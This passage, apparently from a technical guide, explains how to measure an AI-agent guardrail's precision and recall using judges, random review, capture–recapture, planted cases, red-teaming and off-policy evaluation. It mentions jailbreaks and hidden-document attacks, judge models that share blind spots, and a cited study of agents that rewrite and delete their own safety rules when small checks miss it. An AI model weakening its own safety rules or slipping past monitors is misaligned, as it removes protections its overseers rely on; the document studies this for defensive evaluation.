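With the tuned method, 400 reviews give an estimate about as precise as 560 reviews would give alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) reports a similar gain on 568 real agent conversations that experts had labelled as safe or risky. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, called 65.5% of the conversations risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts. With 100 expert labels, the tuned method corrected this bias and gave intervals as narrow as 143 expert labels would have given alone. Handling each type of application separately raised that equivalent to 157 labels.

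Risky conversations made up about half of that dataset, so a team whose flags are 4% harmful should be more careful. Martinon and colleagues suggest collecting at least 50 human labels before relying on the usual confidence intervals, but 50 flags from the example would contain only about two harmful ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed to detect an effect of a given size. Other new corrections, such as the constrained maximum-likelihood method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), also need some human labels.

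The team could get a more precise estimate from the same 400 reviews by using the judge to choose which flags people read. Reviewers could read all 168 flags that the judge marked and a random 232 of the other 1,832. In the example, they would expect to find 72 harmful actions in the first group and one in the second. Scaling up the second group gives an estimated total of 80, with a 95% range of about 73 to 116, compared with 50 to 128 from the simple random sample. If the judge were poor, the range would be wider, but the estimate would still be valid because reviewers also sample the flags that the judge cleared. Reviewers shouldn't know which group a flag came from.

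### Judges that share the guardrail's errors

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the guardrail will confirm its false alarms. If both come from one model family, they were probably trained on much of the same text and had similar safety training. If the guardrail flags a harmless command because it resembles a destructive one, a related model is likely to make the same mistake and label the flag correct, which makes the guardrail's precision look higher than it is.

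*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and on a larger leaderboard, so did models with the same architecture. Models tended to overrate less accurate models when grading them, especially those from the same provider.

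Switching to another provider may not help much. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models shared more errors even across companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well newer models judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Together they gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across the six leading models in the study, the correlation between errors was about the same for judges from different providers (0.42) as for three Gemini models from Google (0.40).

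Mixing strong and weak models did give more independent errors, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. But on the same test, a vote among the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a vote among eleven mixed models, because independence doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the whole panel. Using a different kind of model may not make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made largely the same errors.

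Shared errors do the most damage when a team measures the judge on the wrong cases. The guardrail wrongly flagged some harmless actions, and these are probably harder to judge than ordinary harmless traffic. If a related judge has 99% specificity on ordinary traffic but wrongly confirms half of the guardrail's 1,920 false alarms, it would mark about 52% of the flags as harmful. A Rogan–Gladen correction using the 99% figure would then put precision at about 57%, when the true value is 4%. Human labels on a random sample of the flags would reveal the error. A judge from another family is still worth choosing if it is accurate enough, but the team would still need those labels.

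### When nobody may read the traffic

Some companies promise customers that no employee will read their data, which rules out human review. *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft paper by Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), offers a partial solution. The method uses labelled data from elsewhere to train or prompt a second model to predict whether each guardrail decision is correct, then applies that model to traffic that people can't see.

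They tested this on three guardrails, using 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), attacks hidden in documents, and benign prompts. In each round, they held back one dataset and built the second model from the other twelve, to simulate unfamiliar traffic. The baseline was the guardrail's own accuracy, because a model that always predicted "correct" would be right exactly as often as the guardrail.

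| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy | Best accuracy in predicting whether it was right | Datasets improved by that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

The best results all came from GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt. Smaller models that the researchers fine-tuned or trained on numerical representations of the text were cheaper but less reliable. Some did slightly worse than assuming the guardrail was always right.

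The gains varied widely between datasets. With Granite Guardian, the weakest guardrail, two of the three prompting methods brought no improvement on two datasets. One was OpenOrca, the only entirely benign dataset, where every guardrail error is a false alarm. The guardrail may have made few errors there, leaving little room for improvement, but a team reviewing would-be blocks most needs to find false alarms. The three guardrails missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs on average and flagged only 6% to 10% of harmless ones, so the study mainly tested whether the second model could spot harmful inputs that the guardrails had missed.

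On unfamiliar data, the models' predicted probabilities also differed from actual accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average. A team that averaged these probabilities to estimate its guardrail's accuracy could be wrong by a similar amount. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to rank decisions, not to measure overall accuracy. They could keep the 24% to 36% of decisions that the second model rated most likely to be correct, with an error rate of at most 10% among them.

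Some privacy rules also forbid a second model from reading the text. To comply with such rules, the researchers replaced each input with a scrambled numerical fingerprint. Accuracy then changed by −0.5 to +3.1 percentage points compared with always trusting the guardrail. At the same 10% error rate, the method could retain 14% of decisions from one guardrail and less than 2% from the other two.

None of these tests resembles the running example, in which the guardrail classifies 99.8% of actions correctly but 96% of its flags are wrong. A company in that position could use the ranking to choose which flags to send to a stronger automated judge. To estimate precision, it would still need some flags that people are allowed to read, perhaps from sessions of employees or consenting customers, and it would have to argue that those flags resemble the rest.

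## Estimating the harms the guardrail misses

The team reviewed flags and estimated that the guardrail caught 80 harmful actions. Recall also depends on how many it missed, which further work on the flags cannot reveal. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this for filters in general in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. For example, two months could have identical flags and labels even if none of the 998,000 unflagged actions were harmful in the first month and all of them were in the second. A method that uses only labels from flagged actions would give the same answer for both months, so its upper limit on misses must be the full 998,000 to hold in both.

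The team therefore has to look among the unflagged actions, which include 20 harmful ones in the example.

### What random review can establish

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions and find no harm. If a share p of all unflagged actions were harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)^3,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher. In general, the 95% upper limit after n clean reviews is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

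At the 0.1% limit, the guardrail would have missed 998 harms (0.1% of 998,000). It caught 80, so recall could be as low as 80/1,078, or 7%. The clean sample isn't evidence that recall is that low, but it can't distinguish a good guardrail from a very poor one. If the guardrail had missed only 20 harms, a sample of 3,000 would still come back clean 94% of the time.

To rule out recall below 50%, the team has to lower the limit to 80 misses, which means reviewing about 37,400 actions without finding a miss (3 × 998,000 / 80). With two reviewers per action, each taking five minutes, that is about 6,200 hours of work. The sample may still not rule out recall below 50%, because it has only a 47% chance of containing none of the 20 misses. If reviewers found one, the limit would rise to about 127 misses, and recall could be as low as 39%.

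These figures are correct only if the count of 80 caught harms is exact. If the team has reviewed only 400 of the 2,000 flags, it has to allow for error in that count too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari combine a lower limit on the harms caught with an upper limit on the harms missed. With 97.5% confidence in each limit, 16 harmful flags out of 400 and 37,400 clean reviews put the lower limit on recall at only about 32%. Reviewing all the flags would remove the error in the number of harms caught, and would take much less work than more random review.

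Choosing cases more cleverly can't avoid most of the labeling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that ruling out m misses among N unflagged cases takes a number of labels proportional to N/m, even for an audit that picks each case based on the previous labels. To rule out 80 misses, an audit with a 5% error rate in each direction needs at least 11,200 labels on average when there are no misses. This minimum applies to audits that are valid wherever the misses are. The methods below that need fewer labels all assume something about where the misses are or what they look like.

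Random review gives a valid estimate only if the team freezes the guardrail before seeing the labels. If developers fix a miss that reviewers found, they need a fresh sample to test the new version. If reviewers notice only 80% of harmful actions, the limit of 998 rises to about 1,250. Reviewers who wrongly mark one harmless action in 1,000 as harmful would report about 37 misses in 37,400 reviews even if the guardrail missed nothing, so someone has to check each reported miss again.

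The usual margin of error is also unreliable when events are this sparse. *CleanScore* (2026) calculated that a standard 95% interval contains the true value 91% of the time in a 50-item audit of 1,000 items with few events. A more conservative interval was wider but contained the true value more than 99% of the time in every setting tested.

A language model could read all 998,000 actions, but its mistakes would far outnumber the harms. With 95% specificity, it would flag about 49,900 harmless actions and perhaps 18 of the 20 harmful ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help, because an error of 0.01 percentage points in the specificity would change the corrected count by more than 100. People could find those 18 by reviewing everything the model flagged, but that would be more work than the 37,400 random reviews.

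### Sampling high scores more often

The guardrail's score gives some indication of where its misses are, since they should be more common just below the threshold than among the lowest scores. Suppose 15 of the 20 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged actions. If the team reviews a random sample of 2,000 of these and 1,000 of the remaining 988,000, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 6% for a random sample of 3,000 from all unflagged actions.

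To estimate the total, the team counts each miss that reviewers find as one divided by its chance of being selected for review. A high-scoring miss counts as five, and a low-scoring one as 988. In most months reviewers would find about three high-scoring misses and no others, for an estimate of 15. About once in 200 months they would also find a low-scoring one, and the estimate would jump to about 1,000. The average over many months is the correct 20, but the estimate for any one month is likely to be too low.

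The upper limit rises. By the rule of three, if 1,000 reviews of low-scoring traffic find no harm, that traffic could still contain up to 2,964 misses. To claim fewer, the team has to assume that harm is rarer where scores are lower. That assumption is plausible for near misses but wrong for a kind of harm the guardrail doesn't recognise, which would get the same low scores as harmless traffic.

Weighted samples are standard for counting rare errors. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) used one to count a classifier's false positives, because an ordinary subsample would often contain none, giving an estimate of zero. Teams can also give each case its own chance of selection instead of dividing cases into bands. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), on evaluation with few labels, describes this approach as more precise and notes that methods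 that assume a particular score distribution can be biased. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses the same approach for classifiers of rare categories, where some other methods need hundreds of labels before they are usable.

The technique also works when evaluators can generate cases instead of drawing them from a log. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models give harmful answers. They sampled answers from a version of each model made unsafe on purpose, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The results matched brute-force estimates with 5–10% of the samples. The unsafe version must be able to produce every answer the original could, or the estimate leaves out some harms. Similarly, every unflagged action in a log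 review needs some chance of being selected.

### A second detector

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch some more. In an example from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a biologist marks seven fish, and 40% of the second catch are marked. The seven are therefore about 40% of the population, which puts the total at about 17.

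The guardrail team can treat the harms a second detector finds as the second catch. Suppose the guardrail catches 80 harmful actions, the second detector catches 60, and 48 are in both groups. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48, or 100. The guardrail caught 48 of the 60 harms that the second detector found, so its recall is about 80%. With a sample of 60 harms, the 95% interval for recall runs from 68% to 88%.

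| | Caught by the second detector | Missed by the second detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught by the guardrail** | 48 | 32 |
| **Missed by the guardrail** | 12 | 8 (estimated) |

The team can observe three of these four numbers, the same counts that *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists for two inspectors checking the same goods. The team can estimate the fourth by assuming that the detectors' errors are independent, so that the second detector is equally likely to catch a harm whether or not the guardrail caught it.

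Independence is a strong assumption for two classifiers. If some harms are hard for both to detect, they will catch the same harms more often than independent detectors would. Suppose a shared blind spot raises the overlap from 48 to 56, while there are still 100 harmful actions and the guardrail's true recall is still 80%. The estimated total falls to 86, and the guardrail's recall appears to be 93%. About two harms appear to have escaped both detectors, when 16 did. Two language models are likely to share blind spots, given how often they made the same mistakes when used as judges.

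A second detector designed to catch what the guardrail misses causes the opposite error, making recall look too low. If the overlap were only 40, the estimated total would be 120 and recall would appear to be 67%. The best second detector uses different evidence, such as files that users later restored from backup. Even then, the estimate won't include harms that leave no trace in either source.

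The counts must also include only confirmed harms. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) simulated a population of 5,000 with 500 ill people and diagnostic signals that were sometimes wrong. With a second sample of 100 people, the standard estimate averaged 697, and its 95% interval contained the true number only 64% of the time. A guardrail team's estimate would be far worse if it counted raw flags, since 96% of them are false alarms. People therefore need to review the second detector's flags, but the 48-out-of-60 calculation doesn't require them to review the guardrail's.

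A random sample can serve as the second catch, and its errors are independent of the guardrail's by design. In simulations with 200 people, 20 of them ill, *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) compared a random sample of 60 alone with a capture–recapture estimate. Capture–recapture reduced the typical error from 9.0 cases to 7.7. But harmful actions in the guardrail example are much rarer than illness was in those simulations, and a random sample of 3,000 actions would contain a harmful one only about a quarter of the time.

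### Planted test cases

The team can also create harmful actions, run them through the guardrail in an isolated environment, and count how many it flags. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), 100 known positives are enough to measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. Teams write their own cases because 100 real violations are hard to find where violations are rare.

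Recall on a test set can differ from recall on real traffic because recall is an average over different kinds of harm, and the test set may contain them in different proportions. Suppose the guardrail catches 95% of obviously destructive commands but only 50% of actions that look normal but exceed the user's permission. If two-thirds of real harms are of the obvious kind, recall on real traffic is 80%. If 90 of 100 planted cases are obvious, recall on the test set is about 90%. Test writers tend to include the harms they can think of, which are often the ones the guardrail's developers had in mind. Planted cases may also be short and self-contained, while the evidence of a real harm may be spread over a long session.

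The team can correct for the mix if it measures recall separately for each kind of harm. In the example, about 63 of the 80 harms caught in real traffic would be obvious and 17 would be of the permission kind. Dividing each count by its recall gives 63/0.95 + 17/0.50, or about 100 harms, and the correct overall recall of 80%. The planted cases of each kind must still be as hard to catch as the real ones. The method also gives no estimate for a kind of harm that the guardrail never catches, because it would require dividing zero by zero.

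Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the security company APIsec, argues more generally that even a perfect test result puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the test to deployment, because the failures could all be of a kind that is rare in the test and common in use. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts from the same collection were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. But the real queries were a sample of ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the collections differ from real attacks.

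Planted tests also need to be larger than they often are. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, studied AI agents that rewrite their own instructions, including written safety rules, and keep an edit if it passes a check on a small batch of tasks. A typical batch contained about four tests for harm, each comparing the old and new instructions on the same task. They calculated how much a check of this kind can detect:

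| What the check should detect | Size needed, or chance of success |
|---|---|
| New harm in 5% of cases, with 4 paired tests | At most a 19% chance |
| New harm in 0.8% of cases, four times in five | About 200 paired tests |
| The difference between harm rates of 0.8% and 2.5%, four times in five | About 700 runs of each version |

Even a rate of 0.8% is 400 times the share of harmful actions among the unflagged ones in the running example. The team would have to review about 77,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions to have an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 20 harmful ones. Comparing the miss rates of two guardrails on real traffic would require reviewing many more.

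So and colleagues also show how repeated tests can make a clean result look stronger than it is. In one group of accepted edits, 189 harm tests produced no new harm, which gives an upper limit of 1.6% if the tests are independent. But the tests used only 58 distinct tasks, and if the repeats added no information, the limit would be 5.0%. The group also included edits that had been accepted partly because no harm appeared, so So and colleagues warn against reading the 1.6% as an ordinary confidence limit.

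Their main finding is that when several safety rules prevent the same harm, deleting one has almost no measurable effect, because the others still work. After one set of instructions lost three of its rules, harm occurred in 2.5% of runs with the original model and 57.5% with a weaker one. An incumbent can hide a new guardrail's misses in the same way, so the team should count a planted action as a miss whenever the new guardrail allows it, even if the incumbent then blocks it.

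### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for harmful cases that a guardrail lets through. A success proves there is a gap, which developers can then fix. But the success rate isn't the guardrail's miss rate in deployment, because testers don't choose their attempts the way real users and agents choose their actions. For example, testers who get 30 of 200 attempts past the guardrail may have modeled later attempts on earlier ones that worked.

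When the testers fail, the strength of that evidence depends on how well they can tell a weak guardrail from an acceptable one. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Starting from even odds, one failed campaign leaves a 10% chance that the system is weak. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, even five independent failures leave a 12% chance. A team can measure the success rate against weak systems by running the same procedure on a guardrail with known weaknesses. The rate against acceptable systems is harder to establish because the team needs a guardrail it already knows to be acceptable.

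The number of independent trials is usually smaller than the number of attempts. If an expert tries 100 prompts and adapts each to the last result, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. Fixed test sets have a milder form of the problem when writers produce many cases from one template. With 25 cases per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, 500 cases provide about as much information as 147 independent ones.

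Reports often leave out the numbers needed to make such an adjustment. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported a problem on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card omitted how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would get a harmful response.

Small test sets can still be useful for finding common failures. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 items. A system that fails once in 100 cases would almost certainly fail at least one of them, but a system that fails once in 10,000 cases would pass them all 81% of the time. The guardrail in the example lets a harmful action through less than once in 10,000 cases.

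### Extrapolating from the scores

If harms become rarer as scores fall, the team might measure the trend near the threshold and extend it to lower scores. Suppose reviewers read the 6,000 highest-scoring unflagged actions, from highest to lowest score. They find eight harms in the first 2,000, four in the next 2,000 and two in the last 2,000. If the number keeps halving, the remaining 992,000 actions contain two more. That makes 16 misses and a recall of 83%.

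In the example, those 992,000 actions contain six harmful ones. Four of these belong to a kind of harm that the guardrail doesn't recognise, so it scores them no higher than harmless actions. The trend near the threshold could not have revealed them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested this kind of extrapolation on a related problem, predicting the worst behaviour in a large deployment from a small test. For each prompt, Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would produce a given harmful output, which can sometimes be measured even when no test produces that output. They transformed these probabilities into scores, fitted a straight line to the ten highest, and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts. The method comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample.

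When forecasting misuse from 900 prompts, the method predicted the highest probability among 90,000 prompts to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across the misuse tests, it underestimated that highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This accuracy is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a large error when estimating what a guardrail misses. If the team's estimate of 20 misses could be wrong by that much, the true number might be anywhere from 2 to 200, and recall anywhere from 98% to 29%.

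A million log entries don't make the fit much more certain because, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains, these methods use only the small part of a sample that lies in the tail. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same source. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a modest change in how people phrase requests might invalidate the forecast.

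### Reporting a bound when the methods disagree

A team that used all these methods could end up with the following results, taking the 80 caught harms as known:

| Method | Misses | Recall | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean random reviews | At most 998 | At least 7% | Reviewers recognise harm |
| Sampling high scores more often | 15 | 84% | Few misses have low scores |
| Second detector | 20 | 80% | The detectors' errors are independent |
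| 100 planted cases | 9 | 90% | Planted cases resemble real harms |
| Extrapolation from scores | 16 | 83% | The trend continues at low scores |

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake, because several of the methods can miss the same harms. An action that looks normal may get a low score, get past the second detector and never occur to the people writing test cases. Agreement between the methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

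Confirmed misses are more informative. Reviewers found 14 among the highest-scoring unflagged actions and 12 through the second detector. The two groups may overlap, but at least 14 harmful actions got through, so recall is at most 85%. The 90% recall from the planted cases is therefore too high an estimate for real traffic. The team should check what kinds of harm the 14 involved and whether the test set contains enough examples of them.

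The rate of missed harms also depends on the denominator. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), which describes how to choose AI decisions to check, distinguishes errors as a share of all decisions from the false negative rate. The first is automatically low when errors are rare. In the example, a guardrail that never flagged anything would miss harm in only 0.01% of actions, but its recall would be zero. A team that reports "missed harms in under 0.1% of traffic" should also report how many actions that is and what it implies for recall.

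An upper limit is the right figure for a safety claim, but it can mislead in further calculations. If the team entered 998 misses into a cost estimate as the expected number, it would overstate the harm fiftyfold. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. If the team divided harms into ten types and added up the ten limits from the same 3,000 clean reviews, it would get 9,980 possible misses instead of 998. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend stating a prior, which is a range of beliefs about the rate before seeing the data, and carrying the full range of uncertainty into the decision. With so few harms observed, the result would depend heavily on the prior, so the team should publish it and show how a more pessimistic one would change the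 answer.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) states the assumptions behind its bound on how often missed failures occur. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new type of failure that appeared at least ten times, and they set a maximum number of new types in advance. If that maximum is ten, their formula shows that an audit of a million cases could rule out, with 95% confidence, any unnoticed type that occurs in more than about 20 cases per million. Stating the assumptions lets readers question them, for example if they doubt that the audit would notice ten examples.

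The guardrail team could report its result in the same form: "The guardrail missed at least 14 harmful actions this month, so its recall was at most 85%. Based on random review, it could have missed as many as 998, which would put its recall at 7%. Our best estimate is 20 misses and a recall of 80%, assuming the second detector's errors are independent of the guardrail's."

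## Valuing a blocking policy from logs

The team now knows roughly how many flags are right and how many harms might get through. To decide whether to enforce the guardrail, it has to estimate from these counts how much better or worse off the company would be with the guardrail on. Statisticians have well-tested methods for such questions, called off-policy evaluation, but a shadow log doesn't meet their main condition.

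Off-policy evaluation uses a log of one rule's decisions to estimate how another rule would have performed. The rule that produced the log is the logging policy, and the rule being valued is the target policy. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that chooses which advertisement to show each visitor. The log records whether the visitor clicked on that advertisement, but not whether they would have clicked on another. The website's operator can use the log to estimate what a new selection rule would have earned, without trying the rule on anyone.

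### Two estimators and a four-row log

Suppose an older guardrail at the company made its decisions partly at random and logged the probability of each one, called its propensity. Here are four rows of that log. Losses are measured in needless interruptions, and the team counts a typical harm as equal to 50 of them.

| Row | Old guardrail's action | Propensity | Cost | New guardrail's action | Weight |
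|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block | 0.5 | 1 | Block | 2 |
| 2 | Allow | 0.5 | 50 | Block | 0 |
| 3 | Allow | 0.8 | 0 | Allow | 1.25 |
| 4 | Allow | 0.8 | 8 | Allow | 1.25 |

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) keeps the rows where the new guardrail would have made the same decision as the old one, and weights each row by one divided by its propensity. The old guardrail blocked actions like the one in row 1 only half the time, so that row counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar action that went ahead. Row 2 gets no weight, because it records the cost of allowing an action that the new guardrail would block. The estimated cost of the new guardrail is (2 × 1 + 0 × 50 + 1.25 × 0 + 1.25 × 8) / 4, or 3 per action.

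The general formula is:

IPS estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

- n is the number of rows, and Σ adds up the rows from i = 1 to n.
- xᵢ is the context, meaning everything the guardrail could see in row i.
- aᵢ is the logged action, "allow" or "block".
- rᵢ is the recorded outcome, here a cost.
- μ(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the propensity, the probability that the logging policy took that action in that context.
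- π(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the target policy would take the same action. For a guardrail with a fixed threshold, it is 1 or 0.

Another approach, the direct method, trains a model to predict the cost of each action and averages its predictions for the target policy's choices. If the model predicts 0.5 for a block and 2 for allowing an unflagged action, the direct estimate is (0.5 + 0.5 + 2 + 2) / 4, or 1.25. The doubly robust estimator starts from these predictions and uses the log to correct them:

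doubly robust estimate = (1/n) × Σ { q(xᵢ, π) + [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × [rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)] }

Here q(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the predicted cost of the logged action, and q(xᵢ, π) is the predicted cost of what the target policy would do. In row 4, the model predicted 2 but the actual cost was 8, so the row contributes 2 + 1.25 × (8 − 2) = 9.5. Row 2 contributes only the prediction of 0.5, because the log doesn't show what a block would have cost. The four rows contribute 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 9.5, and the estimate is their average, 2.75.

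The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) shows that its bias is the average product of the two errors. If the predictions were off by 10 everywhere and the propensities by 5%, the bias would be 0.5. The paper's experiments compared the three methods on nine public datasets with known answers, hiding all but one randomly chosen outcome per row. The direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the IPS ones.

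A good enough model can still be more accurate without the doubly robust correction. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, simulated a system choosing among eleven business tools. In one setting, the direct method's average error was 0.0139 and the doubly robust estimator's was 0.0272, on a scale where a successful task is worth 1. When conditions changed after training, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate, with an average error of 0.0227 compared with 0.0948 for the direct method.

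Small propensities make the estimates unstable. If the old guardrail had blocked actions like the one in row 1 only 1% of the time, that row would have a weight of 100 and add 25 to the average.

These methods also assume that a decision in one row doesn't affect another row. This fails for an agent's steps, since a block at step 4 changes steps 5 to 10. A team can avoid this problem by treating each session as one row, with the decision at the first flag as the action and everything that follows as the outcome.

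### Why a shadow log isn't enough

IPS is unbiased only if the logging policy has some chance of making every decision that the target policy might make in the same situation. This condition, called overlap or support, requires μ(a | x) to be above zero wherever π(a | x) is. In a pure shadow log every action goes ahead, so μ(block | x) is zero for all million actions, and overlap fails for the 2,000 that the new guardrail would block.

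More shadow logs wouldn't help estimate the value of blocking. Two companies could have identical logs even if every blocked agent would find a safe way to finish its task at the first company, while every blocked agent at the second would do the same damage by another route. Enforcement would be worth much more at the first company, but neither has ever blocked anything, so no reweighting of the logs could reveal the difference.

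Software may return a number anyway, by giving the flagged rows a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1. The estimate would then count only the 20 misses, a loss equal to 1,000 interruptions. The true loss would be at least 2,920 interruptions, because the guardrail would also block 1,920 harmless actions. A guardrail that blocked all million actions would get the best possible estimate, a loss of zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that IPS leaves out exactly the outcomes of the actions that the logging policy never took. This omission makes the guardrail look better than it is because the missing outcomes are losses, whereas in advertising they are usually gains and leaving them out makes a new policy look worse.

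The doubly robust estimator has the same problem, though less obviously. Its outcome model has to predict what happens after a block from logs that contain no blocks, and the logged outcomes can't correct those predictions because every flagged row has a weight of zero. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) notes that any error in the predictions then carries directly into the estimate.

The direct remedy is to randomise, for example by blocking a small random share of the flagged actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that a log of uniformly random actions gives the best worst-case result when the analyst knows nothing about the policies to evaluate or their likely outcomes. For a guardrail, that would mean blocking about 500,000 of the million actions at random, which would be far too disruptive.

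### The break-even point

Without any blocks in the log, the team has to bring in the effect of a block from elsewhere. It needs three quantities:

- h, the cost of one harm
- c, the cost of one wrong block
- e, the share of flagged harm that enforcement would actually prevent, after subtracting any harm that comes back by another route or that the block itself causes

The earlier break-even figure of 24 needless interruptions per harm counted only flagged actions and assumed that every block works. With e included, enforcement prevents 80 × e harms and causes 1,920 wrong blocks:

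monthly gain = 80 × e × h − 1,920 × c

The gain is positive if h/c is greater than 24/e. If half of the blocks work (e = 0.5), preventing one harm must be worth more than avoiding 48 needless interruptions.

The formula also gives the lowest precision at which enforcement is worthwhile, 1 / (1 + e × h/c). The right-hand column of this table uses the team's own value of 50 interruptions per harm:

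| Share of flagged harm prevented (e) | Break-even value of h/c | Precision needed if h/c is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 2.0% |
| 75% | 32 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 48 | 3.8% |
| 25% | 96 | 7.4% |

From a sample of 400 flags, the team estimated precision at between about 2.5% and 6.4%. That whole range is above the 2% minimum the team set in advance, but they set that minimum assuming that every block works. If only half do, the minimum is 3.8%, which falls within the range, so the sample doesn't show whether precision is high enough.

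Doctors use nearly the same calculation to judge diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A team that can't agree on h/c could ask its managers at what probability of harm they would want an action blocked. If a block reliably prevents the harm, an answer of 4% implies that h/c is 24.

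Precision averaged over all flags can also hide flags that aren't worth acting on. Suppose the 1,000 lowest-scoring flags contain only eight of the 80 harms. If h/c is 50 and every block works, enforcing all 2,000 flags would produce a net monthly benefit equal to avoiding 2,080 interruptions. Enforcing only the 1,000 highest-scoring flags would raise that to 2,672, because the other 1,000 would prevent only eight harms and cause 992 wrong blocks. The team should therefore apply the break-even test to each band of scores as well as to the total.

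### Finding out what a block prevents

The value of e depends largely on what happens after a block. *SafeMCP* (2026) argues that logged runs accurately represent guardrails that only stop the agent, because the run is the same up to the point where the guardrail ends it. For such a guardrail, e is close to 100% within the session, though a user could start again. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, instead gives the agent the reason for a block, and the agent then proposes a revised action. The log of an unblocked run doesn't contain that revision.

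In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers compared 300 guarded runs of a coding agent with runs of the same agent without the guardrail. The guardrail prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs and introduced abnormal behaviour in seven. If all runs count equally, the new problems offset about one in 18 of the gains. The agent also lost some legitimate work in 29 (22%) of the 129 successful runs. If 22% of correct blocks in the running example did as much harm as a wrong block, the break-even ratio would rise only from 24 to about 24.2, because wrong blocks far outnumber correct ones.

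A team can estimate its own e by branching confirmed harmful sessions at the flagged step, as described earlier. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, uses such branches to compare nine kinds of intervention, including warnings, approval requests and blocks.

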